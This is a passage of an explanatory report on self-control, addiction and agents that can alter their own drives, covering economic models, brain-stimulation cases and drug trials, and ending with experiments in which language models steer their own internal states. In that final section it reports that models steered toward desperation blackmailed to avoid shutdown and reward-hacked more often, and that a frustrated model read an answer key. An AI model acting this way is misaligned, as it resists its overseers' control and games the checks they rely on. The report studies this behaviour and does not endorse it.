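A change in preferences doesn't by itself justify restricting one's later choices. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man shopping at 3 pm who prefers fish for dinner but will prefer meat by dinner time. Knowing that his preference will change isn't enough for him to decide which to buy, because he also needs a reason to count one of the preferences as the right one. Someone who always orders too much in restaurants, when hungry and surrounded by the smell of food, has such a reason to order in advance.

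Shefrin and Thaler's model, published in its final form in 1981, divides a person into a planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls current spending and cares only about that. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers, and can influence them in two ways. It can impose rules, such as a pension plan or a ban on borrowing. It can also change a doer's utility function through a parameter θ, which Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of as guilt.

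Suppose there are two doers and 8 units of money, and a doer who spends c gets

√c − θc

Without guilt, the first doer spends everything. Guilt makes it stop at c = 1/(4θ²), but also makes it enjoy each unit less. The planner adds up the two doers' satisfaction.

| Method | First doer spends | Second doer spends | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.83 |
| Best level of guilt (θ = 0.40) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 3.16 |
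| Rule that divides the money equally | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

Guilt helps the planner restrain the doers, but it also spoils their enjoyment of what they spend. The planner therefore makes the first doer spend much less than an equal share. The rule does better here because it leaves the doers' enjoyment intact. But rules often need outside enforcement and don't allow for exceptions well, so people combine the two methods. For example, many let themselves borrow for a house or a car but for nothing else.

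Shefrin and Thaler assume that the planner can make a doer want less only by reducing the doer's overall satisfaction. This matters because the planner counts satisfaction as the altered doer will feel it. If the planner could increase each doer's pleasure from any level of spending, it could, like the hedonistic agent, raise total satisfaction without improving how the money is spent.

In describing the work that won Thaler the 2017 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) says that people may be able to work out an optimal plan, but self-control problems prevent them from carrying it out. In Thaler's planner-doer model, such a person is a limited agent who can gain by altering a drive, even if the planner's standard for judging the result stays the same. Applied to addiction, the model implies that only the doer endorses the craving.

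### Investing in patience

In *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, Becker and Mulligan (1997) model people who work to discount the future less, for instance through education or by imagining their later lives more vividly. A person's discount factor then depends partly on how much they have invested in raising it, and therefore on their wealth, life expectancy and addictions.

The result depends heavily on which discount factor is used to evaluate the investment. Suppose someone expects 10 units of utility this year and 10 next year, and has a discount factor of 0.8, for a discounted total of 18. By giving up 1 unit this year, this person can raise the discount factor to 0.95. With the new discount factor, the total rises to 9 + 9.5 = 18.5, but with the old one it falls to 9 + 8 = 17. Becker and Mulligan's consumers use the new discount factor, so the investment counts as a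 gain partly because it puts more weight on utility they would have received anyway.

The zero point of the utility scale also matters. If we subtract 9 from each year's utility, every comparison between ways of spending money stays the same, but the totals become 1.8 without the investment and 0.95 with it. By the current standard, investing in patience can be worthwhile only if it leads to better behaviour, so it can help only a limited agent.

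It is also unclear whether people are acquiring patience. In *Future Orientedness*, Knowles and Postlewaite (2023) found that the answers Americans gave in the 1970s about planning for the future helped predict how fast their household wealth grew over many years and whether they smoked. They conclude that the differences between people have more to do with effective planning than with discounting. Someone who learns to plan better may therefore save more without valuing the future any more than before.

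### Choosing how to judge one's life

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) allow people to choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. A person with worldview A who considers adopting B scores each future action as

λ × (value according to A) + (1 − λ) × (value according to B)

At λ = 1 the person uses the current standard, and at λ = 0 the new one. On this theory, most people fall in between. "Mindset flexibility" is the theory's term for the willingness to give weight to the new worldview, so a lower λ means more flexibility.

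Suppose a smoker can see smoking either as one of life's pleasures or as a threat to health:

| Worldview | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 5 | 1 |
| Health | 0 | 7 |

If the smoker now holds the pleasure worldview, continuing to smoke is worth 5 per period. Adopting the health worldview and quitting is worth λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 7, or 7 − 6λ, so the smoker changes if λ is less than one third. Quitting is worth 5.8 at λ = 0.2, but only 4 at λ = 0.5. The smoker would be happier as a convinced non-smoker in both cases, but the less flexible smoker, with λ = 0.5, won't change.

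Bernheim and colleagues prove that with two such worldviews, people immediately adopt one and keep it. A long enough ban on smoking would make this smoker adopt the health worldview immediately and keep it after the ban ended.

The outcome differs if one worldview makes a person happier whatever they do. If smoking is worth 6 instead of 0 under the health worldview, the smoker can feel better by adopting a little of that worldview and continuing to smoke. But each step makes the next more attractive, and the smoker foresees ending up with a life that the present worldview rates at 1. In the model, such people change their worldview gradually and give up the old behaviour only at the last step. If they can also choose their own flexibility, they make themselves as inflexible as possible while they still favour the old behaviour, which slows the change. This supports only a weaker form of the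 preservation argument, because they delay the change in their values but do not prevent it.

Whether a smoker endorses the craving to smoke depends on their worldview at the time. After that worldview changes, the smoker sincerely rejects a craving they once sincerely valued, and neither judgment is an error.

### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, keep Becker and Murphy's stock of past use but change how people discount. Their smokers put an extra discount on everything after the present. A reward d periods away has the weight

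b × γ^d

where b is less than 1, while an immediate reward has a weight of 1. (Economists usually call this number β, which here stands for inverse temperature.)

Suppose a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure when smoked and does 12 units of harm later, with b = 0.7 and γ = 1. Today's cigarette is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so the smoker smokes it. But today the smoker values tomorrow's cigarette at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, and so plans to quit tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, that cigarette is worth 1.6 and the smoker smokes it too. A smoker who foresees this would give up as much as 1.4 units today to prevent tomorrow's cigarette, while one who doesn't will keep planning to quit the next day and keep smoking.

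The behaviour of smokers gives some support to this account. Gruber reported in a research summary for the NBER (2003), an American economics research organisation, that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. The average smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts fail within a week. Becker and Murphy could reply that these people are still looking for an easier way to quit, but present bias explains more directly why a smoker plans to quit and then gives up within days.

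If smokers are time-consistent, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at about $30 a pack, some 100 times the harm to others. They calculate that even modest time-inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

That argument judges smokers by their long-term plans. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla point out in *Time Inconsistency and Welfare* that a tax alone benefits today's smoker at the expense of the same person's future selves, who want less self-control. In their example, preventing tomorrow's cigarette gives today's smoker a gain of 1.4 but tomorrow's smoker a loss of 1.6. They suggest that people could instead buy a licence when they start to smoke, which would commit them to paying cigarette taxes later but compensate them for it. A present-biased addict endorses today's craving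 and rejects all later ones, so each day the addict endorses a craving they rejected the day before.

People may be able to reduce their own present bias. Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias*, a preliminary extension of Becker and Mulligan's model, let people invest in how vividly they imagine their future well-being. If v is this vividness and a is a fixed discount on future well-being, then

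b = v/(1 + v) and γ = a(1 + v)

With a = 0.6, raising v from 0.5 to 0.6 increases b from 0.33 to 0.38 and γ from 0.90 to 0.96, so the same effort makes a person less present-biased and more patient. The model predicts that wealthier people, and those who find it easier to imagine the future, will invest more.

### Cravings that work as mistakes

An addict may also act on a craving without endorsing it, even in the moment. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that past use makes people more sensitive to cues that trigger this mistake, and that addicts understand the problem and try to manage it. A cue, such as the sight of a bar, may put a person into a "hot" mode that leads to use regardless of their preferences. An earlier version, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), explains that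 cues change how the brain represents the decision without changing the underlying preferences.

Addicts of this kind can still plan rationally when they are calm. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of putting a recovering drinker into the hot mode, and drinking would reduce their long-run utility by 10 units. The expected loss from going is 5, so it makes sense to stay away if the party itself is worth only 3. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by cues. An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether an addict endorsed a particular act.

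The neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed a mechanism for such mistakes in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In ordinary learning, the prediction error disappears once the learned value matches the reward. Redish assumed that drugs such as cocaine also produce a dopamine signal, D, that prediction can't cancel:

prediction error = the larger of (reward − expected value + D) and D

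The error therefore never falls below D. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a D of 1, a drug with no other reward gains 0.1 in value with every use. Its value exceeds that of an alternative really worth 5 after 51 uses and reaches 10 after 100, while the value of food that gives a reward of 1 never passes 1.

An addicted agent's learned values favour the drug, but they wrongly predict what the drug delivers. If the agent knew this, it would reject the drug by its own current standard. Addiction resembles wireheading in this respect, because the drug corrupts the signal that is supposed to track rewards.

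An animal that already expects a reward after one cue usually learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the reward is no longer surprising. Psychologists call this blocking. Redish's model assumes that a drug always produces a prediction error, so it predicts that blocking should not happen with drugs. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats and cocaine, and found that the first cue did block learning about the second. At least in that experiment, the rats seem to have learned to predict the drug's effect, which counts against the model's assumption that the error never goes away.

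### Misjudging future cravings

All the planning described so far depends on knowing how strong a craving will be. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people expect their future tastes to be too much like their present ones. If s is a person's present state and s′ the future one, then

predicted utility of c in s′ = (1 − a) × u(c, s′) + a × u(c, s)

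Here u gives the true utility of c in each state, and a measures the bias. At a = 0 the prediction is correct, and at a = 1 people assume their tastes won't change.

In the two-period example, the first unit of smoking is worth 2 + S before counting any later harm, where S is the stock built up by past smoking. It is worth 2 to someone with no stock and 8 to someone with a stock of 6. With a projection bias of 0.5, a person who has never smoked expects it to be worth only 5 at a stock of 6, and so underestimates the craving. An addict with a stock of 6 also expects it to be worth 5 once the stock has gone, when the true value is 2. Projection bias can therefore make it too easy to start smoking and too hard to stop, because addicts overestimate how much they will miss smoking once their stock has gone.

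In 1998, the psychologists Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. When the snack would arrive at a hungry time of day, 78% of the hungry choosers picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56% of the others. When it would arrive after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. The workers allowed for their future hunger, since they chose differently for different times of day, but their present hunger also affected their choices.

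Researchers have found the same pattern with drugs. Gary Badger and colleagues reported in 2007 that people in treatment for heroin addiction valued an extra dose of their medication more highly just before their regular dose than just after it, even if they would not receive it for five days. In a 2008 study by Michael Sayette and colleagues, smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving. The people in both studies were experienced users, so having had many cravings doesn't remove the bias.

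### Do smokers respond to future prices?

If smokers look ahead, they should smoke less before an expected price rise. Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested this in 1994 with cigarette sales and prices in American states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower in years before a price rise, and later studies of cigarettes and other drugs mostly had similar results.

Gruber and Köszegi found serious problems with this test. Smokers could rarely have known the next year's price, since of the 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996, states had enacted only 8 a year or more in advance. The data also recorded sales to shops, which may rise before a tax increase because people stock up. If prices rose fastest in the states where smoking was already declining, future prices would be linked to current sales even if nobody looked ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for different trends in each state, the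 result reversed, and higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year.

The test can also indicate addiction where there is none. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard method to Canadian national consumption data, and milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. Consumption of many goods changes slowly from year to year, and their simulations showed that if prices also respond even slightly to demand, the method tends to show that current consumption depends on future consumption.

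In their own test, Gruber and Köszegi looked at smoking between the enactment of a cigarette tax increase and the date it took effect, a gap of at least a month for 68 of the increases. They used American birth records, which cover about 4 million births a year and since 1989 have recorded how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell after a state enacted an increase but before anyone had to pay it. Pregnant women are not typical smokers, but this is much better evidence that some smokers look ahead.

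Smokers' responses to announced taxes don't show that their preferences are consistent over time, because a present-biased smoker also cares about the future, only less, and responds in nearly the same way. Gruber and Köszegi couldn't distinguish consistent smokers from present-biased ones with their data. Becker and Murphy observed that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per person 11 years after the government's first report on the dangers of smoking, published in 1964. This rules out smokers who care nothing about the future, but it doesn't show that smokers weigh the future as they would want to.

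### An experiment with phones

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know both how much people consume and what they choose for their future selves. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Randomly chosen participants received a bonus for using these apps less for three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Current use therefore depends on past use, as Becker and Murphy's stock model requires.

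The participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. People who fully understood their own habits would have started cutting back at once, to make the later reduction easier. The participants barely cut back, which suggests that they gave little thought to how their present use would affect what they wanted later.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own future use, without being paid to, and used the apps 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks. Someone who always followed their own plans would have no reason to set such limits. Participants also tended to use the apps more than they had predicted, so they were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from their model that these problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that people would still choose most of their use if they could fully control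 it.

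## What people do with direct control over a drive

Some people and laboratory animals have had direct control over a reward or their desire for it. Those with electrodes in their brains have often used them to increase reward, while other people take drugs to make alcohol less attractive. A time limit on an app gives less direct control, because it restricts use without weakening the desire to use the app.

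### Rats that stimulate their own brains

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for electric current delivered to certain parts of their brains. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats run uphill over hurdles or endure foot shocks to reach a lever that stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in the reward system. With continuous access, they may press the lever for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion.

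Electrical self-stimulation of the brain is close to wireheading, but whether a rat does it depends on where the electrode is. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided the current at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no clear effect on motivation.

James Olds called the sites that rats would stimulate "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in 1977 he wrote that it was still an open question whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by watching rats' faces while they tasted sugar. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but they showed no more signs of enjoying the sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads more, as rats do at bitter tastes. The stimulation had made them want food more without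 making them like it more. The stimulation itself might still have felt pleasant, but we can't tell that from a rat pressing a lever for it.

### Patients who held the controls

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that stimulated electrodes in their brains. One, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times in a three-hour session, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. He protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", but did not quote him as calling it pleasant.

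*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case that lasted much longer. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the strength of the current herself. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Continuous stimulation at 75% of the maximum heightened them, and she often added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints part of the account.

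One woman had a device that let her stimulate herself with an electric current. At the worst times she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years, her compulsive use came to be accompanied by frequent anxiety attacks and almost complete inactivity.

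At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. She resembled a present-biased smoker, who plans not to smoke tomorrow but still smokes today. The difference is that the stimulator could reward her again within moments of her getting it back.

### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, published a case in which the doctors kept control of the setting. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes it in detail. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had reduced his symptoms, and he had come to hospital for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10.

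| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which brought his mood and anxiety close to normal and would not drain the $5,000 battery too fast. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher voltage. He felt fine, but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

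Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people's moods need to be able to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. In their article, Synofzik and his colleagues compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, which patients don't calibrate for themselves. They objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness in this way would benefit the person, and that the treatment was expensive, but they did not think it was necessarily unethical. The patient accepted the decision and went home at 3 volts, but after a short time he stopped coming to his check-ups.

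The patient's request differs from compulsive pressing. He made it for the weeks ahead, a day after the test, while at a setting that left him feeling normal. He also didn't want as much stimulation as possible, since he had already found 5 volts too much. He wanted a better mood, but the doctors wanted evidence that a better mood would improve his life.

Specialists disagree about how often such requests would escalate. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist, expects that stimulating the reward system will produce "people who demand more and more current". She treats depression by stimulating a different part of the brain. Schlaepfer, who stimulates the reward system, told Nautilus that his team had never seen hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, in patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle. When patients received too much current, their worst reaction was a tingling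 feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

In 2008, Schlaepfer's team also described patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. With it on, one man decided to visit Cologne Cathedral, and he went the day after his operation. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again. These patients gained new wishes without noticing any change in how they felt, so they would have had no obvious reason to keep turning up the current if they had controlled it.

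### Taking naltrexone before a drink

Naltrexone lets people make alcohol less rewarding. It blocks opioid receptors, through which alcohol produces part of its reward. Some people take it every day, and others take a tablet only when they expect to drink, usually about an hour beforehand.

The alcohol researcher John David Sinclair argued that taking it this way should gradually weaken the craving as well. The learning rule from the start of this report shows how. Suppose a drink normally gives a reward of 1, the drinker has learned to expect that, and the tablet halves that reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected value of a drink falls from 1 to 0.67 after ten drinks with the tablet. After ten more drinks without it, the expected value climbs back to 0.89. On this account, the craving fades only if the drinker takes the tablet consistently and drinks while it is working.

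Blocking opioid receptors can also reduce other pleasures. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* reports that people got less pleasure from erotic pictures after taking naloxone, a related drug. This is one reason to take such a drug only before drinking. But the drinker then has to decide each time whether to take it, and can skip the tablet on the evenings when the craving is strongest.

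### Semaglutide and alcohol

Semaglutide mimics GLP-1, a hormone that the gut and brain both make. Doctors prescribe the drug for diabetes and obesity, and some patients reported losing interest in alcohol as well as food.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) tested this with 48 people who met the criteria for alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. Half received a weekly injection of semaglutide and half a placebo. The dose was 0.25 mg for four weeks and 0.5 mg for the next four, with an optional increase to 1 mg in the ninth week.

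Before treatment and again after eight weeks of it, the participants came to a laboratory stocked with their favourite drink. They could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Semaglutide did not affect whether they drank or how long they waited. Among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less, with a medium to large effect.

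The results outside the laboratory were similar. People on semaglutide drank on as many days as those on placebo, but had fewer drinks on those days and reported weaker cravings. Their number of heavy drinking days also fell more over time. The difference in average drinks per day, counting days without alcohol, was not statistically significant. Semaglutide therefore seems to have had more effect on how much people drank once they started than on whether they started.

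#### Larger doses and longer trials

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, compared up to 2.4 mg of semaglutide a week with placebo over 26 weeks. The 108 participants had obesity and were seeking treatment for their drinking, and all were offered cognitive behavioural therapy.

| Change after 26 weeks | Placebo | Semaglutide |
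|---|---|---|
| Share of days with heavy drinking | −26 points | −41 points |
| Alcohol per 30 days | −1,026 g | −1,550 g |
| Craving score (0 to 30) | −6.1 | −9.2 |
| Body weight | −2.2 kg | −11.2 kg |

After adjustment for how much people drank at the start, semaglutide prevented about four heavy drinking days a month. For comparison, Klausen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a long-acting injection of naltrexone prevented about 1.2. No trial has compared the two drugs in the same people, so this doesn't establish that semaglutide works better.

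A blood marker of drinking also fell in the semaglutide group but did not change in the placebo group. Participants on placebo had reported drinking much less, so some of their reported improvement may not have been real. To hide who was getting the drug, the staff had participants wear blindfolds and listen to music during injections. But 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group, so many participants could probably have guessed which one they were getting.

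A third trial, with 135 participants over 24 weeks, tested semaglutide tablets at 3 to 7 mg a day (*GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*). The drug did not meet its main goal of reducing the craving that alcohol cues provoked in a laboratory. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* that it did reduce heavy drinking days and alcohol-related problems, but not how often people drank.

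#### Which drive does it lower?

Lower craving scores suggest that semaglutide weakens the drive to drink, but people may also drink less because they feel sick or full. In the Danish trial, people who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is unlikely to be the reason people drank less, because it was mostly temporary. They could not rule out weight loss as an explanation, since only three people on the drug lost less than 2.5 kg. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) suggests comparing semaglutide with other treatments that cause similar weight loss.

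There is little sign so far that people on semaglutide lose interest in much more than food and alcohol, as they should if it lowered reward sensitivity in general. Depression scores did not change significantly in the first trial, and ratings of psychological health improved slightly more with semaglutide than with placebo in the second. The evidence on smoking is mixed. Semaglutide reduced cigarettes per day among the 13 smokers in the first trial, but had no significant effect among the 31 in the second.

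### How many people use these drugs

Few people with alcohol use disorder take any medication for it. Hendershot and colleagues put the figure in the United States at under 2% and attribute it to stigma, the small number of approved drugs and poor awareness of them. Even in the Danish trial, where most participants had severe alcohol use disorder, only two of the 108 had ever taken naltrexone for it.

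Most people who join a semaglutide trial stay in it. In the first trial, 42 of 48 participants completed their visits through week nine. In the Danish trial, 48 of the 54 people on semaglutide reached week 26, compared with 40 of the 54 on placebo. Four of the six who left the semaglutide group did so because of side effects. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained a semaglutide prescription elsewhere, so they evidently wanted the drug, though perhaps to lose weight.

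These figures probably overstate how many people would keep taking semaglutide in ordinary life. A nurse gave every injection in the Danish trial, and participants did not have to buy the drug or remember to use it. According to Singh and Das, no randomised trial has shown that the benefits last after people stop.

Far more people take GLP-1 drugs for other reasons, and some of them drink less without having planned to. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used a GLP-1 drug. Nearly half of the users who drank when they started the drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey relied on memory, but it suggests that people who take a drug that lowers a drive haven't always decided to lower that drive.

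### Restricting the options instead

A commitment device makes a drive harder or more expensive to act on without changing the drive itself. The economist Frank Schilbach tested one in a three-week experiment, published in 2019, with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. He paid some of the drivers more on days when they arrived sober. They drank less during the day, and their savings rose by 50%. When Schilbach let drivers choose, many made their own drinking more expensive by choosing payments that depended on sobriety over unconditional payments that were at least as large.

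Disulfiram, an older drug for alcohol use disorder, works similarly. It deters people from drinking by making them ill if they do, but it doesn't reduce their desire to drink. People using either method still have to resist the craving, whereas semaglutide and naltrexone may weaken it.

A long-acting injection can lower a drive and also keep the person from quickly raising it again. A drinker who takes semaglutide on Monday can't undo the dose on Saturday night, whereas a naltrexone tablet would be easy to skip.

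### Does control over reward always push it up?

People who take naltrexone before drinking choose to reduce the reward they get from alcohol. The rats and the thalamic patient turned their own reward up, but the naltrexone users show that an agent able to adjust its reward won't always do so.

| Case | Who has control | Time to take effect | When the choice is made | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
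| Rat with a lever | the rat | immediate | between pulses | up |
| Thalamic electrode | the patient | immediate | often during stimulation | up, with requests for limits |
| Accumbens electrode | the doctor | immediate | a day after the test | patient asked for more, doctor refused |
| Naltrexone tablet | the patient | about an hour | before drinking | down |
| Semaglutide in trials | patient and clinic | weeks | at a weekly visit | down |

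Speed and timing are a better explanation for the difference than having control oneself, because people who take naltrexone also decide for themselves. When a reward follows within a second, ordinary learning strengthens whatever produced it, whether or not the agent planned or approved of it. An injection that causes nausea now and weakens a craving weeks later has no immediate reward to reinforce taking it, so people take it because of what they expect and want for the future.

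This comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Neither group could freely choose the direction of the change, because the electrodes could add reward and the drugs could only remove it. The people in the drug trials had volunteered, and doctors are more likely to publish a case of compulsive self-stimulation than one in which a patient didn't adjust the stimulation. The German patient is also a partial exception, since he asked for more happiness after a day's thought. A better test would give the same people control over the same drive, with changes that took effect immediately in one condition and a week later in the other.

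A person who takes naltrexone before drinking comes close to having direct control over a drive within a single evening. Alcohol is a quick way to increase reward, and the drinker chooses to make it less rewarding by taking the drug an hour before the first drink.

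## What language models do with control over their internal states

Researchers can change a language model's internal activity by adding numbers to it while the model runs. In 2026, several teams let models operate such controls themselves. Their experiments show what models choose and write, but not whether models feel anything. In this section, words such as "pain" and "calm" refer to the texts that researchers used to find a pattern of activity.

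Outside researchers need open models for this work because they can't access the internal activity of closed ones. Apart from one early test, the models in the self-steering and relief experiments had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. These models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Steering vectors

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list in dozens of layers before it chooses the next token. To make a steering vector for calmness, researchers run the model on stories with a calm narrator and on stories with a neutral one, and subtract:

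v = (average activations for calm stories) − (average activations for neutral stories)

They then steer the model by adding v to its activations in one or more layers:

new activations = activations + dose × v

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for calm stories and (1, 2) for neutral ones, their difference, v, would be (2, −1). Adding v at a dose of 0.5 would change activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5). A negative dose pushes the model away from calm, and a very large dose makes it repeat itself or write nonsense.

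A steering vector differs from a drive weight in that it may change what a model chooses, or only the subject and tone of what it writes. Researchers have to experiment to find out which.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence its choices. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the largest effects. In one test, a model learns that it faces shutdown and could use blackmail to prevent it. Steering the model towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The same steering raised the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, from 5% to 70%.

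States that arise without steering are usually weaker, but they can also affect behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, expressed more frustration and broke more rules when Jhaveri and colleagues simply rejected its answers. Its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced frustration and rule-breaking.

### Forty vectors as tools

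In April 2026, Scott Sauers and colleagues gave Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a tool for adjusting a feature of its own activity. They encouraged it to experiment and asked it to rate its emotional state from 0 to 100. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (June 2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute gave models a choice of steering vectors. They instead recorded which vectors a model used and in what circumstances.

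The researchers used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. The 40 vectors included emotions such as "calm" and "melancholic", mental states such as "focused" and "dissociated", real drugs such as caffeine and LSD, and drugs from fiction. For most vectors, another model wrote about 150 stories with a narrator in that state. The Qwen models could use one tool to take any vector at any dose and another to clear the effects. In early trials they often took so much that they could no longer call the clearing tool, so the researchers added a monitor that intervened when the text broke down.

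When the models had no task and could explore freely, both chose "creative", "focused" and "curious" most often, each about twice as often as any other vector. In a placebo version, the tools looked the same but had no effect on the models. The models still often wrote as if intoxicated, so what a model writes after applying a vector is poor evidence of the vector's effect.

Comparing real steering with the placebo also shows which choices depended on the steering. Negative vectors, such as "melancholic" and "anxious", made up roughly three times as large a share of Qwen3-8B's choices with real steering as with the placebo. Qwen3-32B's share hardly changed. Black and Bloom can't say why Qwen3-8B did this. It may have been testing how vectors offset one another. The models tended to follow "anhedonic" with "blissful", which would fit this explanation, but this happened only ten times.

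Qwen3-8B also took further doses of the same vector much more often than Qwen3-32B did, including of "melancholic". Black and Bloom treat a repeated dose as closer to a real preference than a first choice, which can depend only on the vector's name. But the first dose is already influencing the model when it chooses the next, so a repeated dose reflects the model's new standard more than the one it had before the first dose. It may also mean only that the first dose was too weak to have much effect.

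#### Maths problems and frustrating users

The models behaved very differently when they had a task. In about 1,000 runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, neither model used a vector when steering was optional. When the instructions required steering, both complied, usually with vectors such as "focused" or "creative". Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed about the same. Leaving the vectors alone did not hurt the models' performance on an outer objective, answering correctly.

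Black and Bloom then tried a deliberately frustrating task. A simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds, and some of the problems had no solution. Qwen3-8B used a vector in about 10% of runs when the user's tone was neutral or aggressive, but in up to 68% when it was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B did so in less than 10% of runs whatever the tone.

Qwen3-8B mostly took "focused" and "creative" here too, but its second most frequent choice was "dumbed_down", which it had never taken when exploring freely. The comparison is not exact because this task had a shorter menu, with mostly productive vectors and a few odd ones. In some runs the model took "honest" and then said more bluntly that the problem was impossible. It rarely gave a reason before taking a vector.

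Black and Bloom call this self-medication, but a higher rate of tool use doesn't show that the vectors relieved anything. They ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and warn that the work is rough. A stronger test would impose a state on a model, offer a way to remove it, and check whether the model removes bad states more often than other states.

### Removing an imposed state

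Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, using OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made one vector from passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. A positive dose of the vector pushed the model towards the pleasant passages, and a negative dose pushed it towards the unpleasant ones.

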